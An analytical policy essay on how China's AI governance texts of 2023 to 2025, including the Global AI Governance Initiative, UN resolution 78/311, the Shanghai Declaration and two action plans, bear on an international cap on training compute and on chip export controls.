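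Much of the Initiative is about risk. In the fifth proposal, China calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for "tiered and category-based management". A compute threshold would work well here as a first step in deciding which models need testing. A Chinese negotiator could still object that the tiers are supposed to be based on risk, and that compute is only a rough proxy for it. China did not say whether "management" of the riskiest tier could include a ban.

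The same proposal contains the best argument for a cap. Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and the words "ensure" and "always" rule out any acceptable rate of failure. If nobody knows how to control systems above a certain size, a developer can meet this standard only by not building them. But a company confident in its own methods would say it already complies. The sentence is also addressed to research and development organisations (研发主体), not to states.

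Zhang had gone further in July. He wanted humans to be able to press the stop button (停止键, which the UN's English record renders as "pause button") at critical moments. He also said that leading technology companies should avoid developing or using risky technologies that might have serious negative consequences, which comes close to arguing that some models should not be trained at all. The Initiative includes neither the stop button nor the call for companies to show restraint.

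*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites the speech and one of the Initiative's other proposals as grounds for hope. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The proposal it quotes encourages countries to develop technologies for governing AI and to use AI to counter AI risks. This is a weak signal, because a filter that catches forged videos would satisfy the proposal, and China could adopt every such tool without limiting the size of any model. The clause on human control is much closer to what MIRI wants.

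The Global AI Governance Initiative relates safety to development in two phrases that don't quite agree. The first is that AI should develop "on the premise of ensuring social security", where "social security" means the safety of society, not pensions. The Chinese word for "premise", 前提, is the ordinary word for a precondition, so safety would have to be ensured before development could proceed. But in the introduction China also asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", which gives neither priority. A government could quote either phrase to support or oppose a compute cap.

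In the last proposal, China again calls for equality, asking for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries in AI development and governance. A compute limit that applies the same terms to every country would provide equal rules, but it can still preserve the advantage of those already ahead and so fail to provide equal opportunities. China did not say what should happen when the two conflict.

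A separate proposal on "fairness and non-discrimination" concerns bias that enters AI while people collect data, design algorithms and develop products. It lists nationality among the forbidden grounds for discrimination, but it does not cover whether one country may refuse to sell chips to another, so it helps critics of export controls less than it seems to.

The procedure China favours would make any binding limit slow to agree. The Initiative calls for wide participation, "consensus-based decision-making", a gradual approach and full respect for differences between national policies. Consensus would let China block a limit written by others, but it would also let any other participant block a limit that China wanted. A gradual approach suits a reporting threshold that governments can adjust as they learn, but it suits a cap much less if the cap's supporters are right that a single training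 run could cause unacceptable harm.

China supported "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI, which would "coordinate" (协调) major issues of development, security and governance. An agency that enforced a compute cap would need inspectors and access to data centres. China proposed neither, though it asked for AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace.

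China's support for open source is harder to reconcile with a compute limit. In the Initiative, China wants countries to make AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms". Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone with enough chips can train the model further, and no government can recall the copies. Supporters of a limit would probably want to exempt the most capable models from open release, but the Initiative contains no such exception.

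### Two readings of an equal right to develop AI

The fourth proposal opens with the underlying principle. In the official English, all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of their size, strength or social system. The Chinese wording is firmer, because all countries "have" (都有) the right rather than "should have" it. It also applies equality to developing and using AI rather than to the right itself. The legal scholar Backer (2024), in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]* translates it more literally as a right to develop and use AI "equally".

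One can read the clause as giving every country a right to develop AI. Any cap on compute would then infringe that right, even if it applied to every country, just as a ban on all newspapers would infringe freedom of the press even though it treated every publisher alike. A government that wanted unlimited compute could cite the clause, and could add that China had already treated access to technology as part of a right to development in its campaign for the peaceful use of technology.

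On the other reading, it is a right to equal treatment, so a country could complain only if others were allowed to do something it was not. A treaty that capped China at 10^25 FLOP and the United States at 10^26 would violate this right, but one that capped every country at 10^26 would not.

The second reading fits the rest of the Initiative better. China attached conditions to AI development throughout, including human control, testing and respect for international law, so it can't have meant that countries may develop whatever they like. The words about size, strength and social system are also typical of a rule against discrimination, because they list the grounds on which nobody may treat a country worse.

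Chinese commentary mostly suggests the same. In a January 2024 essay that Backer reprints, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies contrasted the equal right with the "small circles" (小圈子) of Western cooperation, such as AUKUS and the US–EU Trade and Technology Council. Lu complained that such groups exclude others and help certain countries keep their technological lead. Fu Cong, who succeeded Zhang at the UN, told the Security Council in December 2024 that China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". According to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024), he said these barriers undermined every country's right to use new technologies "on an equal footing".

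But equal treatment may not be enough for countries with almost no AI industry. In October 2024, China's delegation told the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons ban, that developing countries wanted to develop AI equally, use it peacefully and share in its knowledge (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*). The delegation called aid to these countries one of the Initiative's core elements. A universal compute cap would meet the demand for equal treatment but provide no aid, and a country that has never trained a large model would gain little from being allowed to train one as large as America's.

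### How officials explained the Initiative in 2023

On the day of Xi's speech, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) listed what the ministry called the Initiative's core components. These included the testing system, the UN institution, help for developing countries and the sentence against exclusive groups. The ministry left out the sentence on supply chains and coercive measures, which is the one closest to chips. It also left out the clause on human control, although it did want AI to be "controllable". The summary therefore contained little about American export controls or losing control of AI.

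In early November, Gao Lin, who headed the cybersecurity coordination bureau of China's internet regulator, told a standards conference that the Initiative should guide the drafting of technical standards and feature in international exchanges, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Gao was proposing practical uses for a non-binding document, and none involved limits on compute.

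Later that month, officials at a seminar in Beijing were blunter about the United States, though still without naming it as the target. Global Times' *China-proposed Global AI Governance Initiative receives positive feedback* (2023) reports that they described the Initiative as a strong objection to certain countries' technological monopoly and unilateral restrictions. Gao said some developing countries had praised its emphasis on fairness, because a few rich countries should not write the rules for AI. He also defended China's domestic regulation, saying that it drew "red lines" but was not meant to stop new technology from developing, and that more than 30 Chinese models had already completed the regulator's filing process.

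Lu later described the aim of governance similarly, as making AI safe while always keeping development going (在始终维持发展进程的基础上). A testing threshold would easily meet that standard, but a cap that stopped the largest training runs might not, unless its defenders could persuade China that smaller models left enough room for progress. Lu is only one scholar, and others emphasize different aims. Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, in another essay that Backer reprints, called preventing risk the Initiative's main purpose and thought that global governance needed a unified standard.

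At the Beijing seminar, Liu Bochao of the industry ministry made the remark most relevant to a compute limit. Liu called common development the "foundational step" for cooperation on governance, and asked how countries could govern AI jointly if barriers and mistrust already divided them over its development. The Initiative does not say that development must come first. As a negotiating position, though, that sequence would require Washington to relax its chip controls before China would discuss a limit on both countries. American officials would want the limit first, since chips are hard to get back once sold. Liu did not rule out talks in the meantime. Xi and President Biden had just agreed in San Francisco to hold government talks on AI, and Liu invited American companies to set up joint AI research institutes with Chinese partners.

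## 2024: the UN capacity-building resolution and the wording all states accepted

China could word its 2023 Initiative as it liked, but it needed milder language for a resolution that the United States would support. It drafted Resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. "Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions, and most of the resolution concerns training, funding and internet access. A few clauses bear on who may obtain AI technology, and China and the United States both accepted them, partly because each could interpret them in its own way.

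### From the American resolution to the Chinese one

The United States went first with resolution 78/265, on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which the General Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador to the UN, had worked since December to win China's support, and American diplomats accepted comments from 120 countries. Developing countries got the text to mention threats to jobs and to list electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reports that China joined the co-sponsors at the last minute.

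China's diplomats sought other governments' support in much the same way. They held four rounds of consultations with member states as well as bilateral talks, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). When they submitted the draft on 25 June, it had 28 sponsors, including Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and Indonesia but no Western country. Another 115 had joined by the day of adoption, including the United States, Britain, Russia and Ukraine, according to UN General Assembly records, but India never did. Minlu Zhang's China Daily report, *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (2024), calls the United States a "last-minute addition".

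Japan and the Netherlands also became sponsors, although both restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Governments rarely sponsor a text that they think condemns their own policy. Whatever China meant by the clauses on access, the countries behind the main chip controls evidently did not think they had agreed to lift those controls.

The draft that the UN General Assembly issued in June has the same wording as the final resolution. No earlier draft is public, so it is unclear whether China asked for a clause on chips or sanctions and gave it up, or never asked. The UN's press summary of the meeting, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, reports a Chinese speech introducing the text but no American statement on it.

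China reused wording from the US-led March resolution in its own text. It used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" throughout, which *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), an article in the American Journal of International Law, traces to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. China also repeated that resolution's warning about "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI, and its aim of bridging digital divides "between and within countries".

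In March the Assembly warned that badly made or misused AI could hinder progress towards the UN's development goals. In July it referred to that danger more vaguely as "potential risks and challenges". It now used "hinder" for what unlawful actions might do to AI development, which made other governments one source of the risk to development.

### The clauses on access

The Assembly came closest to the dispute over chips in the preamble, where it expressed concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hold back AI development and global cooperation. A Chinese diplomat could say that this means sanctions and export controls, and could cite as precedent the 2030 Agenda, the development plan that every UN member adopted in 2015. In that plan, governments urged one another to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law and the Charter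 and impede development. The Assembly reaffirmed the plan at the start of resolution 78/311.

An American diplomat could accept every word and reply that the chip controls are lawful. China challenged them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States answered that national security was not for that organisation to judge. No ruling had settled the point when the Assembly met. The Assembly gave no examples of unlawful acts that hold back AI, so the diplomat could also offer examples other than chip controls, such as hackers stealing a company's designs.

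Like the Initiative, this paragraph would pose little obstacle to a compute limit set by treaty, but a coalition that refused chips to outsiders would first have to show that the refusal was legal.

The preamble also emphasises that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI. This is weaker than the equal rights China had claimed in the Initiative, because nobody has clearly done wrong if a state lacks an opportunity. The same sentence calls for respect for intellectual property, which mostly protects the companies and countries that already own some. China can still argue that a laboratory forbidden to buy the best chips does not have an equal opportunity to develop AI, while the United States can reply that the sentence states a hope and leaves each government to decide how to pursue it.

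The clause raises the same difficulty for a universal compute cap as the Initiative's call for equal opportunities, because a cap does little for a country without enough chips to reach it. A cap might still narrow the gap by stopping the leading countries while others caught up.

The Assembly was more specific about technology transfer, and the wording favours the seller. The resolution encourages developed countries, and developing countries able to do so, to increase cooperation that includes transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase that also appears in the preamble. This means nobody has to transfer technology on terms they reject, so a government that refuses to license a chip sale can say that it has not agreed.

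China can reply that the parties to a chip sale are usually companies. If Nvidia wants to sell and a Chinese cloud company wants to buy, the two have agreed on terms, and the American government is preventing the transfer. This argument is reasonable as economics but weaker as a reading of the clause, because the Assembly was asking member states to cooperate, which leaves a government free to withhold its own consent.

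In paragraph 4 the Assembly calls on states to "address major structural impediments and lift obstacles", including by expanding access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills. This could be read to cover chips and compute, since export controls are ordinarily considered obstacles and data centres are infrastructure. But the stated purpose is "universal and meaningful digital connectivity", which suggests cables, mobile networks and affordable internet service. The United States could fund all of those in Africa, refuse to sell China any advanced chips, and still claim to be following the paragraph.

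In the Initiative, China had used the word "barriers" for those that states impose on one another. The resolution uses the word only in paragraph 8, which is about barriers that people face, including women, children, persons with disabilities and people in remote areas, so China would struggle to cite that paragraph against an export control.

China has quoted paragraph 6 more than any other. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems at every stage of their life cycle. The preamble lists development, sale and procurement among those stages. China can argue that nobody can develop or procure a modern AI system without chips, so a rule that bars chip buyers based on where they are headquartered makes the business environment discriminatory.

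The US government can answer that the paragraph is about AI systems and a chip is only one component. It can also use the paragraph against China. The same journal article describes China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which prohibit services from producing content such as that "inciting subversion of state power". An American company that will not censor its chatbot therefore cannot lawfully offer it to the Chinese public.

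China would presumably defend those rules on the grounds that they bind Chinese companies too. The same appeal to formal equality would work equally well for a compute cap that applied to every company in the world. A licensing system would be harder to reconcile with paragraph 6 if it let the few companies that already train the largest models continue and turned new applicants away. The Assembly also asks states in the next paragraph to enable "fair competition" in the AI market, which gives late entrants a second objection.

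### Safe systems and civilian uses

In paragraph 6, the Assembly asked for open and equal treatment only for systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy". A government could therefore restrict a dangerous model and still say that it respected the paragraph.

Chinese summaries tend to leave out the condition. Zhang quotes Ambassador Fu Cong as saying that the resolution advocates "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment", and the announcement by Fu's mission used the same shortened wording. The condition may have been omitted only for brevity, as is usual in press releases, but someone who read only the summary would think the promise of equal treatment covered every AI system.

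The condition is less useful because it is unclear which systems satisfy it. The preamble calls for systems that are reliable, explainable and ethical, among other things, and that fully respect human rights and international law. Developers cannot fully explain how their largest models reach an answer, so a strict reader might conclude that no frontier model qualifies, while a lenient one could accept a developer's own safety report. The Assembly did not set up a body to decide between these readings, and a government that wanted to keep a rival out could call the rival's systems unsafe.

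As with the Initiative's risk tiers, a compute threshold could help by identifying the training runs that need examination. The Assembly counted "evaluation" and "testing" among the stages of a system's life, and recognised that improper design and development, for instance "without adequate safeguards", can create risks. Risks can therefore arise before a system reaches its users. A regulator who wanted to examine a model during training could cite that paragraph, though the Assembly did not propose such examinations.

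The resolution did not mention keeping AI under human control, which China had demanded in the Initiative. Its nearest term, "human-centric", usually means that AI should serve people's interests. However, the Assembly was more careful about open-source AI than China had been. It noted both "positive benefits" and "potential risks" and asked states to consider them before using such systems more widely. A treaty that kept the weights of the most capable models private would fit that wording better than it would fit the Initiative's call to make AI technologies available under open-source terms.

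The resolution's preamble confines it to the "non-military domain" and adds that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The United States justifies its chip controls largely by the military uses of advanced computing, so it can argue that the clauses on access do not apply to them. China can reply that most of the affected buyers are civilian companies. The exclusion does not specify how to classify a chip that has both civilian and military uses.

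The exclusion of military AI means that the Assembly's remarks about safeguards and trustworthy systems cover a company's commercial training run but not the same run in an army's laboratory. Any limit meant to prevent loss of control would have to cover both, since a military model that escapes its operators' control is no less dangerous than a civilian one.

The resolution does not mention compute, chips, semiconductors, export controls, supply chains or unilateral coercive measures. China's resolution on peaceful uses of technology later that year did name coercive measures, and the Assembly had never been able to adopt that resolution without a vote. Comparing only two texts proves little about why the AI resolution passed so smoothly, but naming coercive measures would have met an objection that Western governments have raised for decades.

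### Two accounts of the same text

On the day of the adoption, Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" but criticized the US Treasury's 21 June proposal to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. "We are firmly opposed to these sanctions," he told reporters, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He said the rule would not help AI develop healthily and would divide the world over standards and rules. He also linked it to paragraph 6, saying that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. He called on the United States to lift the sanctions.

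The United States justified the rule on national security grounds. The draft would ban some investments that could threaten national security and require companies to report others, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Fu did not discuss that justification. He also did not explain how a resolution that the United States had just sponsored could oblige it to drop the rule, though politically he hardly needed to. He quoted paragraph 6 within hours of its adoption, which showed other governments how China intended to use it.

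The investment rule is also more directly relevant to compute limits than Fu's remarks suggest. The final version, which the Treasury issued in October 2024, banned investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, among others. The European Union's safety threshold is the same number. China objected to the American rule because it singled out China and cut off capital. Those objections would apply whatever the number was, so they are no reason to expect China to object to 10^25 as a reporting threshold for everyone.

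The US mission's spokesperson, Nate Evans, gave a quite different account the next day, saying negotiators had shaped the resolution to "further the vision and approach the U.S. set out in March". Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote that it "fully embodies the core principles" of Xi's Initiative. The shared phrases support Evans, at least on wording. The resolution does reflect the Initiative's emphasis on developing countries and equality, but "fully" is too strong because the text omits China's complaints about exclusive groups and broken supply chains, as well as its demand for human control.

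Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's role in governing AI and called the UN the most inclusive forum, according to Razdan in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. But the Assembly supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in development cooperation. It asked UN agencies to help with AI within their existing budgets and asked the Secretary-General for a report on developing countries' difficulties. It did not ask anyone to assess dangerous models or discuss limits on them.

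Bloomberg called the resolution "largely symbolic", which is a fair description of its practical effects. The resolution is more valuable as evidence of what the two governments could jointly accept in 2024. Both were willing to endorse equal opportunities and safe systems in the same document, as long as it did not specify what either meant for chip sales.

### The Shanghai Declaration

Three days later, on 4 July 2024, China published the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance at the World AI Conference. Unlike the resolution, it did not need American approval. The declaration uses "we" throughout, as a treaty or joint statement might, but the published text, which UNCTAD reproduces in Chinese and English, lists no governments that agreed to it. Its demands on access are plainer than the General Assembly resolution's.

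The Declaration promises to "promote fair distribution of AI infrastructure" and "avoid technical barriers". Fair distribution goes further than wider access, because a country can gain some access to data centres while others keep nearly all of them. The Chinese verb, 分配, is the ordinary one for allocating or sharing out. The Declaration does not specify who would distribute the infrastructure, or whether this would include what companies have already built. China has far more computing power than most of the developing countries it speaks for, so a serious attempt at fair distribution would also raise questions about China's share.

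A freeze on new data centres would fail this standard, but a common ceiling that poorer countries could build up to would come much closer to what the Declaration calls for. A cap would be easier to defend in Shanghai if its supporters proposed an allocation of computing power as well as a maximum.

"Technical barriers" is an awkward translation of 技术壁垒, which can equally mean barriers to obtaining technology. The surrounding words, on technology transfer and infrastructure, suggest this meaning. In trade law, however, "technical barriers" are product standards and testing requirements that make it harder to sell goods abroad. If the phrase had the trade-law meaning, a duty to test every model trained above a certain amount of compute could itself be a barrier to avoid. That objection would not be decisive, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers lets governments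 set such requirements for safety, as long as they restrict trade no more than necessary.

The Declaration also calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" in developing and using AI, without discrimination of any form, and for respect for every country's right to "independent development" (自主发展). A government that disliked a compute cap could cite that right, as it could cite the Initiative's right to develop AI. But the same sentence goes on to encourage countries to write AI policies suited to their own conditions, so the right is mainly about countries choosing their own laws. A treaty that a country joins by choice is compatible with that, though pressure to join might not be.

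The Declaration leaves safety mostly to national governments. It encourages each country to build a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, and asks industry to regulate itself as well. International bodies would share their practices in testing and certification. The Declaration also supports a governance mechanism of "global scope" with the UN as its main channel, but does not assign model testing to that mechanism. National reporting thresholds, each set by its own government, would fit this design reasonably well.

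### The Capacity-Building Action Plan

China gave the UN a larger role in safety work that September. Foreign minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a meeting that China and Zambia co-hosted on carrying out the July resolution, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. The plan consists mostly of China's offers to build joint laboratories, cooperate on models for farming and medicine, and hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.

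One of its goals, under the heading of safety, reliability and controllability, is of a different kind. In it, China upholds "fairness and nondiscrimination" and supports global, interoperable frameworks for assessing AI risks, along with standards and a governance system, all within the UN and with attention to developing countries' interests. The Chinese version is slightly more specific than the English because it refers to *safety* risks (安全风险), though 安全 also covers security. China also wanted countries to jointly assess the risks of AI "R&D and applications".

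This clause comes closer than any other Chinese text of 2024 to a safety limit that applies to everyone. In it, non-discrimination is a principle for regulating AI safely, whereas in paragraph 6 of the resolution it is a principle for doing business. Because the clause includes the risks of research and development, it would give governments grounds to examine a model before its release, perhaps starting from a common compute threshold.

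| Subject | Resolution 78/311, 1 July | Shanghai Declaration, 4 July | Capacity-Building Action Plan, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | "Equal opportunities"; a non-discriminatory business environment for safe systems | Equal rights, opportunities and rules, free of discrimination | Non-discrimination in assessing and governing risks |
| Infrastructure | Wider access | "Fair distribution" | Chinese help in building it |
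| Technology | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Transfer, and no "technical barriers" | Joint research and supply-chain cooperation |
| Safety tests | Evaluation and testing as stages in a system's life | National systems based on risk levels | Global frameworks under the UN |
| Chips or computing power | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The plan still lacks much of what a compute cap would need. China wanted the frameworks to be "interoperable", which suggests several national systems that can recognise one another's results, and a single ceiling on compute has no obvious place in such an arrangement. The Chinese verb for judging risks together, 研判, means to study and assess, and implies no power to inspect a laboratory or halt its work. China also described no assessment result that would lead a government to forbid a model.

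Supporters of a limit would also have to address the interests of developing countries. At a minimum, China would expect those countries to help write the rules. It might also expect the rules to leave them room to grow, or to come with chips and training. In the English version, China calls them "fellow developing countries", so an English reader would reasonably think that China's own interests were also to be protected, though the Chinese version has no equivalent of "fellow".

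Wang's speech was sharper than China's plan. He asked for "openness without building walls, interconnectivity without decoupling, and equality without discrimination" (translated in Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, *Framing AI at the UN*, 2026) and said that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony. The plan contains no such complaint. In July, Fu had similarly kept his attack on the investment rule for the reporters outside.

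Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło found the same restraint on a larger scale. They coded 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025 and counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as other themes. Of 412 overlaps, 165 were with development and only 7 with hegemony and the West. They say China is deliberately vague about AI rules to limit outside scrutiny while keeping its domestic policy flexible. A count of themes cannot establish a motive, and formal speeches may understate how often diplomats raise American policy elsewhere.

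Their explanation does fit the fact that China avoided mentioning chips or computing power in the Declaration and the plan, where no American delegate could object. Negotiation with Washington cannot account for that, so the need for consensus is at most part of the reason the resolution doesn't mention compute either. In mid-2024 China may have preferred words such as "infrastructure", which sound more relevant to countries that still lack a reliable electricity supply.

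The United States would have been less willing to accept the plan's safety clause than the July resolution, because the clause gives the UN a part in governing AI itself. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the second Trump administration seems to have moved away from earlier American support for international institutions in this field, while China's position at the UN has stayed broadly the same. A compute limit negotiated under the UN would now fit the wording of China's 2024 plan better than it would fit American policy.

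## 2025: the Global AI Governance Action Plan and China's AI safety framework

China's main AI texts of 2023 and 2024 did not mention computing power. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for building more of it, faster, but omits the Initiative's complaints about monopolies and coercive measures. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee wrote mostly for domestic regulators and companies, is more direct about chips and lists foreign export restrictions among the risks of AI.

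### From complaints to tasks

The plan appeared on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that the conference "adopted" it and that more than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organisations attended the opening. The official English version, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), uses "we" for those putting the plan forward but does not name any governments among them.

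Most of the Action Plan's thirteen points are about spreading AI through industry, public services and poorer countries. The table compares the plan with the Initiative on subjects related to compute.

| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions by other states | Opposes exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
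| Equality | Equal rights to develop and use AI | "Fairness and inclusiveness" |
| Human control | AI must always remain under it | "Safety and controllability" |
| Managing AI by tiers | "Carry out" | "Explore" |
| Open source | AI technologies in general | Mentions "non-sensitive technology resources" |
| Computing power | Not mentioned | Faster construction and unified standards |
| Chips | Not mentioned | Low-power chips |

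The phrase "technology barriers" in point 2 translates 技术壁垒, which appeared as "technical barriers" in the English version of the Shanghai Declaration a year earlier. The Declaration only promised to avoid such barriers, whereas point 2's stronger call to reduce and remove them implies that they already exist. China did not specify what the barriers are or who put them up. The phrase follows a list of aims that includes platforms for scientific cooperation and better coordination of regulation, so it could cover incompatible testing rules as well as chip controls.

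Point 2 is about barriers to cooperation between countries. A compute cap that binds every country would restrict what companies can do, but it would not be a barrier of that kind. A Chinese negotiator who opposed the cap could make a stronger case by quoting the start of the same point, where China encourages "bold experimentation and exploration".

In his speech opening the conference, Premier Li Qiang named an insufficient supply of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent among the obstacles to AI, Reuters reported. He also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, the closest he came to accusing the United States of monopoly. China Daily's report for foreign readers contains neither remark. It says Li raised concerns about hallucinations, deepfakes and "AI proliferation", offered to work with other countries on software and hardware,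 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Chinese diplomats had similarly divided their message in 2024, when Fu and Wang criticised American policy aloud but kept the criticism out of the texts.

No official explanation for the missing sentences is known. The difference in form may explain part of the change, since the Initiative stated a position and the plan lists actions. Timing may also have played a role. Three days before the plan's release, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, and a milder Chinese plan would have made China look like the more generous partner.

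The plan's softer wording is poor evidence that China had become more willing to accept restrictions on chips. In November 2025, China sent a UN commission the plan and the Initiative in one file, which UNCTAD published. The Initiative came first, with its objections to monopolies and coercive measures intact. In its arms control white paper that month, China also criticised the abuse of export controls.

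Two other omissions affect a universal compute limit more directly. The plan does not repeat the equal right to develop AI, so a government that thought a limit violated this right would have to cite the Initiative. The plan also omits the Initiative's demand that AI "always" remain under human control, which was the best basis in that text for a limit. It uses the weaker word "controllability" instead, paired with safety as a general aim, and does not require anyone to ensure it at all times.

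The English version also describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". If AI is already a public good, a country that withholds the means of making it is excluding others from something that belongs to everyone. The Chinese version says only that AI *can* be such a good (也可以是), which leaves room to reply that some AI systems would not benefit humanity and that nobody should build them.

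### More computing power, and a common way to measure it

Point 4 of the Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, "intelligent computing power" and data centres worldwide. A treaty that froze the number of data centres would directly contradict this, but a cap on the computing power used in each training run would not, because countries could still build data centres and use them for smaller runs, scientific computing or serving existing models to more people. The plan does not mention training runs or the size of models, so it leaves open what the new computing power is for.

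The same point calls for a "unified computing power standard system" (统一算力标准体系), a term China did not define. Within China, regulators have mostly wanted such standards so that data centres with different owners and chips can connect and sell one another capacity.

A compute limit would need common standards too. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Two inspectors who estimated a training run's compute from the number of chips and how long they ran could therefore get totals that differed by a factor of two if they used different speeds. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, one inspector might pass a run that the other would stop. An international standard could specify which figure to use. The choice matters to China because its companies use a mixture of American and domestic chips,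 whose makers report performance in different ways.

China also proposes the "construction and sharing of intelligent infrastructure" (point 3) and encourages the leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training (point 12). A treaty might build on these clauses to make a universal cap more attractive to countries without large data centres, for instance by offering time on shared machines to countries that accept the cap. China proposed the sharing without any such condition.

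Point 12 adds "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country would accept another's test results. A common compute threshold could determine which models need testing. But the clause appears in a list of ways to help developing countries, which could use such a platform to adopt models that Chinese or other foreign assessors had already approved. The platform would also spare Chinese companies repeated tests when they sell models abroad, and neither use requires anyone to monitor training.

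### Clauses that come near a limit

Point 5 has a qualification that the Initiative lacked. China wants to enable the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" (非敏感技术资源), which implies that sensitive ones need not flow freely. If governments agreed that the most capable models were sensitive, they could keep the weights private and still follow the plan.

The clause doesn't support a much broader reading than that. It comes at the end of a passage on open-source communities, technical documents and compatible products, so it concerns software and know-how that developers might publish, and applying it to chip sales would be a stretch. China also didn't define "sensitive". If each government may decide for itself, the United States could call advanced chip designs sensitive, and China could say the same of an algorithm it wants to keep in the country.

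In point 5, China also wants to "lower the thresholds of technological innovation and application". "Thresholds" here translates 门槛, which means barriers to entry, not compute thresholds. A duty to register large training runs would, if anything, raise these barriers slightly, and only for companies that can afford such runs.

Point 7 comes closest to a limit on computing. In it, China proposes that countries "jointly establish AI energy and water efficiency standards". It also contains the only mention of chips, listing "low-power chips" among green technologies to promote. The standards would be international and, like a compute limit, would apply to the physical equipment that AI runs on.

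But efficiency standards regulate computing per unit of electricity, not total computing. A data centre that doubles this ratio meets a stricter standard without computing any less, and it may compute more because each operation costs less. A centre with 100,000 new chips could pass a test that a centre with 500 old ones failed. Efficiency standards might therefore speed up the largest training runs by pushing companies to buy better hardware.

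Energy-efficiency standards might also disadvantage China. Chinese AI chips generally need more electricity than Nvidia's newest to do the same work, partly because export controls deny Chinese chipmakers the best manufacturing equipment. A strict standard would be non-discriminatory on paper, but in practice it would favour countries that can buy American chips. China presumably expects to help write standards that its own data centres can meet.

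The energy clause could be more useful for monitoring. If a standard set a minimum number of operations per unit of electricity, data centres would have to report how much computing they did, and inspectors could compare that figure with their electricity bills. The most common existing measure would not allow this check because it compares a data centre's total electricity use with the part that reaches the computers, which doesn't require counting operations.

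Point 10 covers safety. China again proposes to sort AI into categories and tiers, test it for risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. It did not specify whether a model's tier would depend on compute, abilities, number of users, the industry that uses it or something else. Most of the specific measures are about protecting data and tracing the use of AI services, and these apply once a service exists. China does want developers to follow "secure development standards". A regulator could use those standards to set a reporting threshold, but would have a much harder time using them to ban the largest training runs.

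In point 11, China supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and calls for a digital governance system that respects "developmental differences" (发展差异). This idea, familiar from climate negotiations, favours rules that require less of poorer countries, or give them longer to comply, over identical duties for everyone from the start. A common compute ceiling that poorer countries could build up to would be consistent with it, and with the Shanghai Declaration's "fair distribution".

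### Chip denial as a safety risk

Ten months before the plan, China published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which explicitly addresses chips and export restrictions. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, said it drew up the framework to implement the Initiative. The framework lists 26 risks in two groups. Some are "inherent" in AI, such as hallucinations and leaks of training data, and others arise when people use it, for instance to commit crimes.

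TC260 listed supply chain problems among AI's inherent risks. It warned that certain countries may use unilateral coercive measures, such as technology barriers and export restrictions, to hold back development and "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain". It said this could cut off supplies of chips, software and tools.

This passage closely follows the Initiative's sentence on coercive measures, but it names export restrictions and chips, which the Initiative did not. Its English text also includes "maliciously," a word the Initiative's translators left out. TC260's English text pairs "technology barriers" with export restrictions, which is modest evidence that the same words in the Action Plan refer to chip controls, among other things. The evidence is only modest because translators choose phrases loosely.

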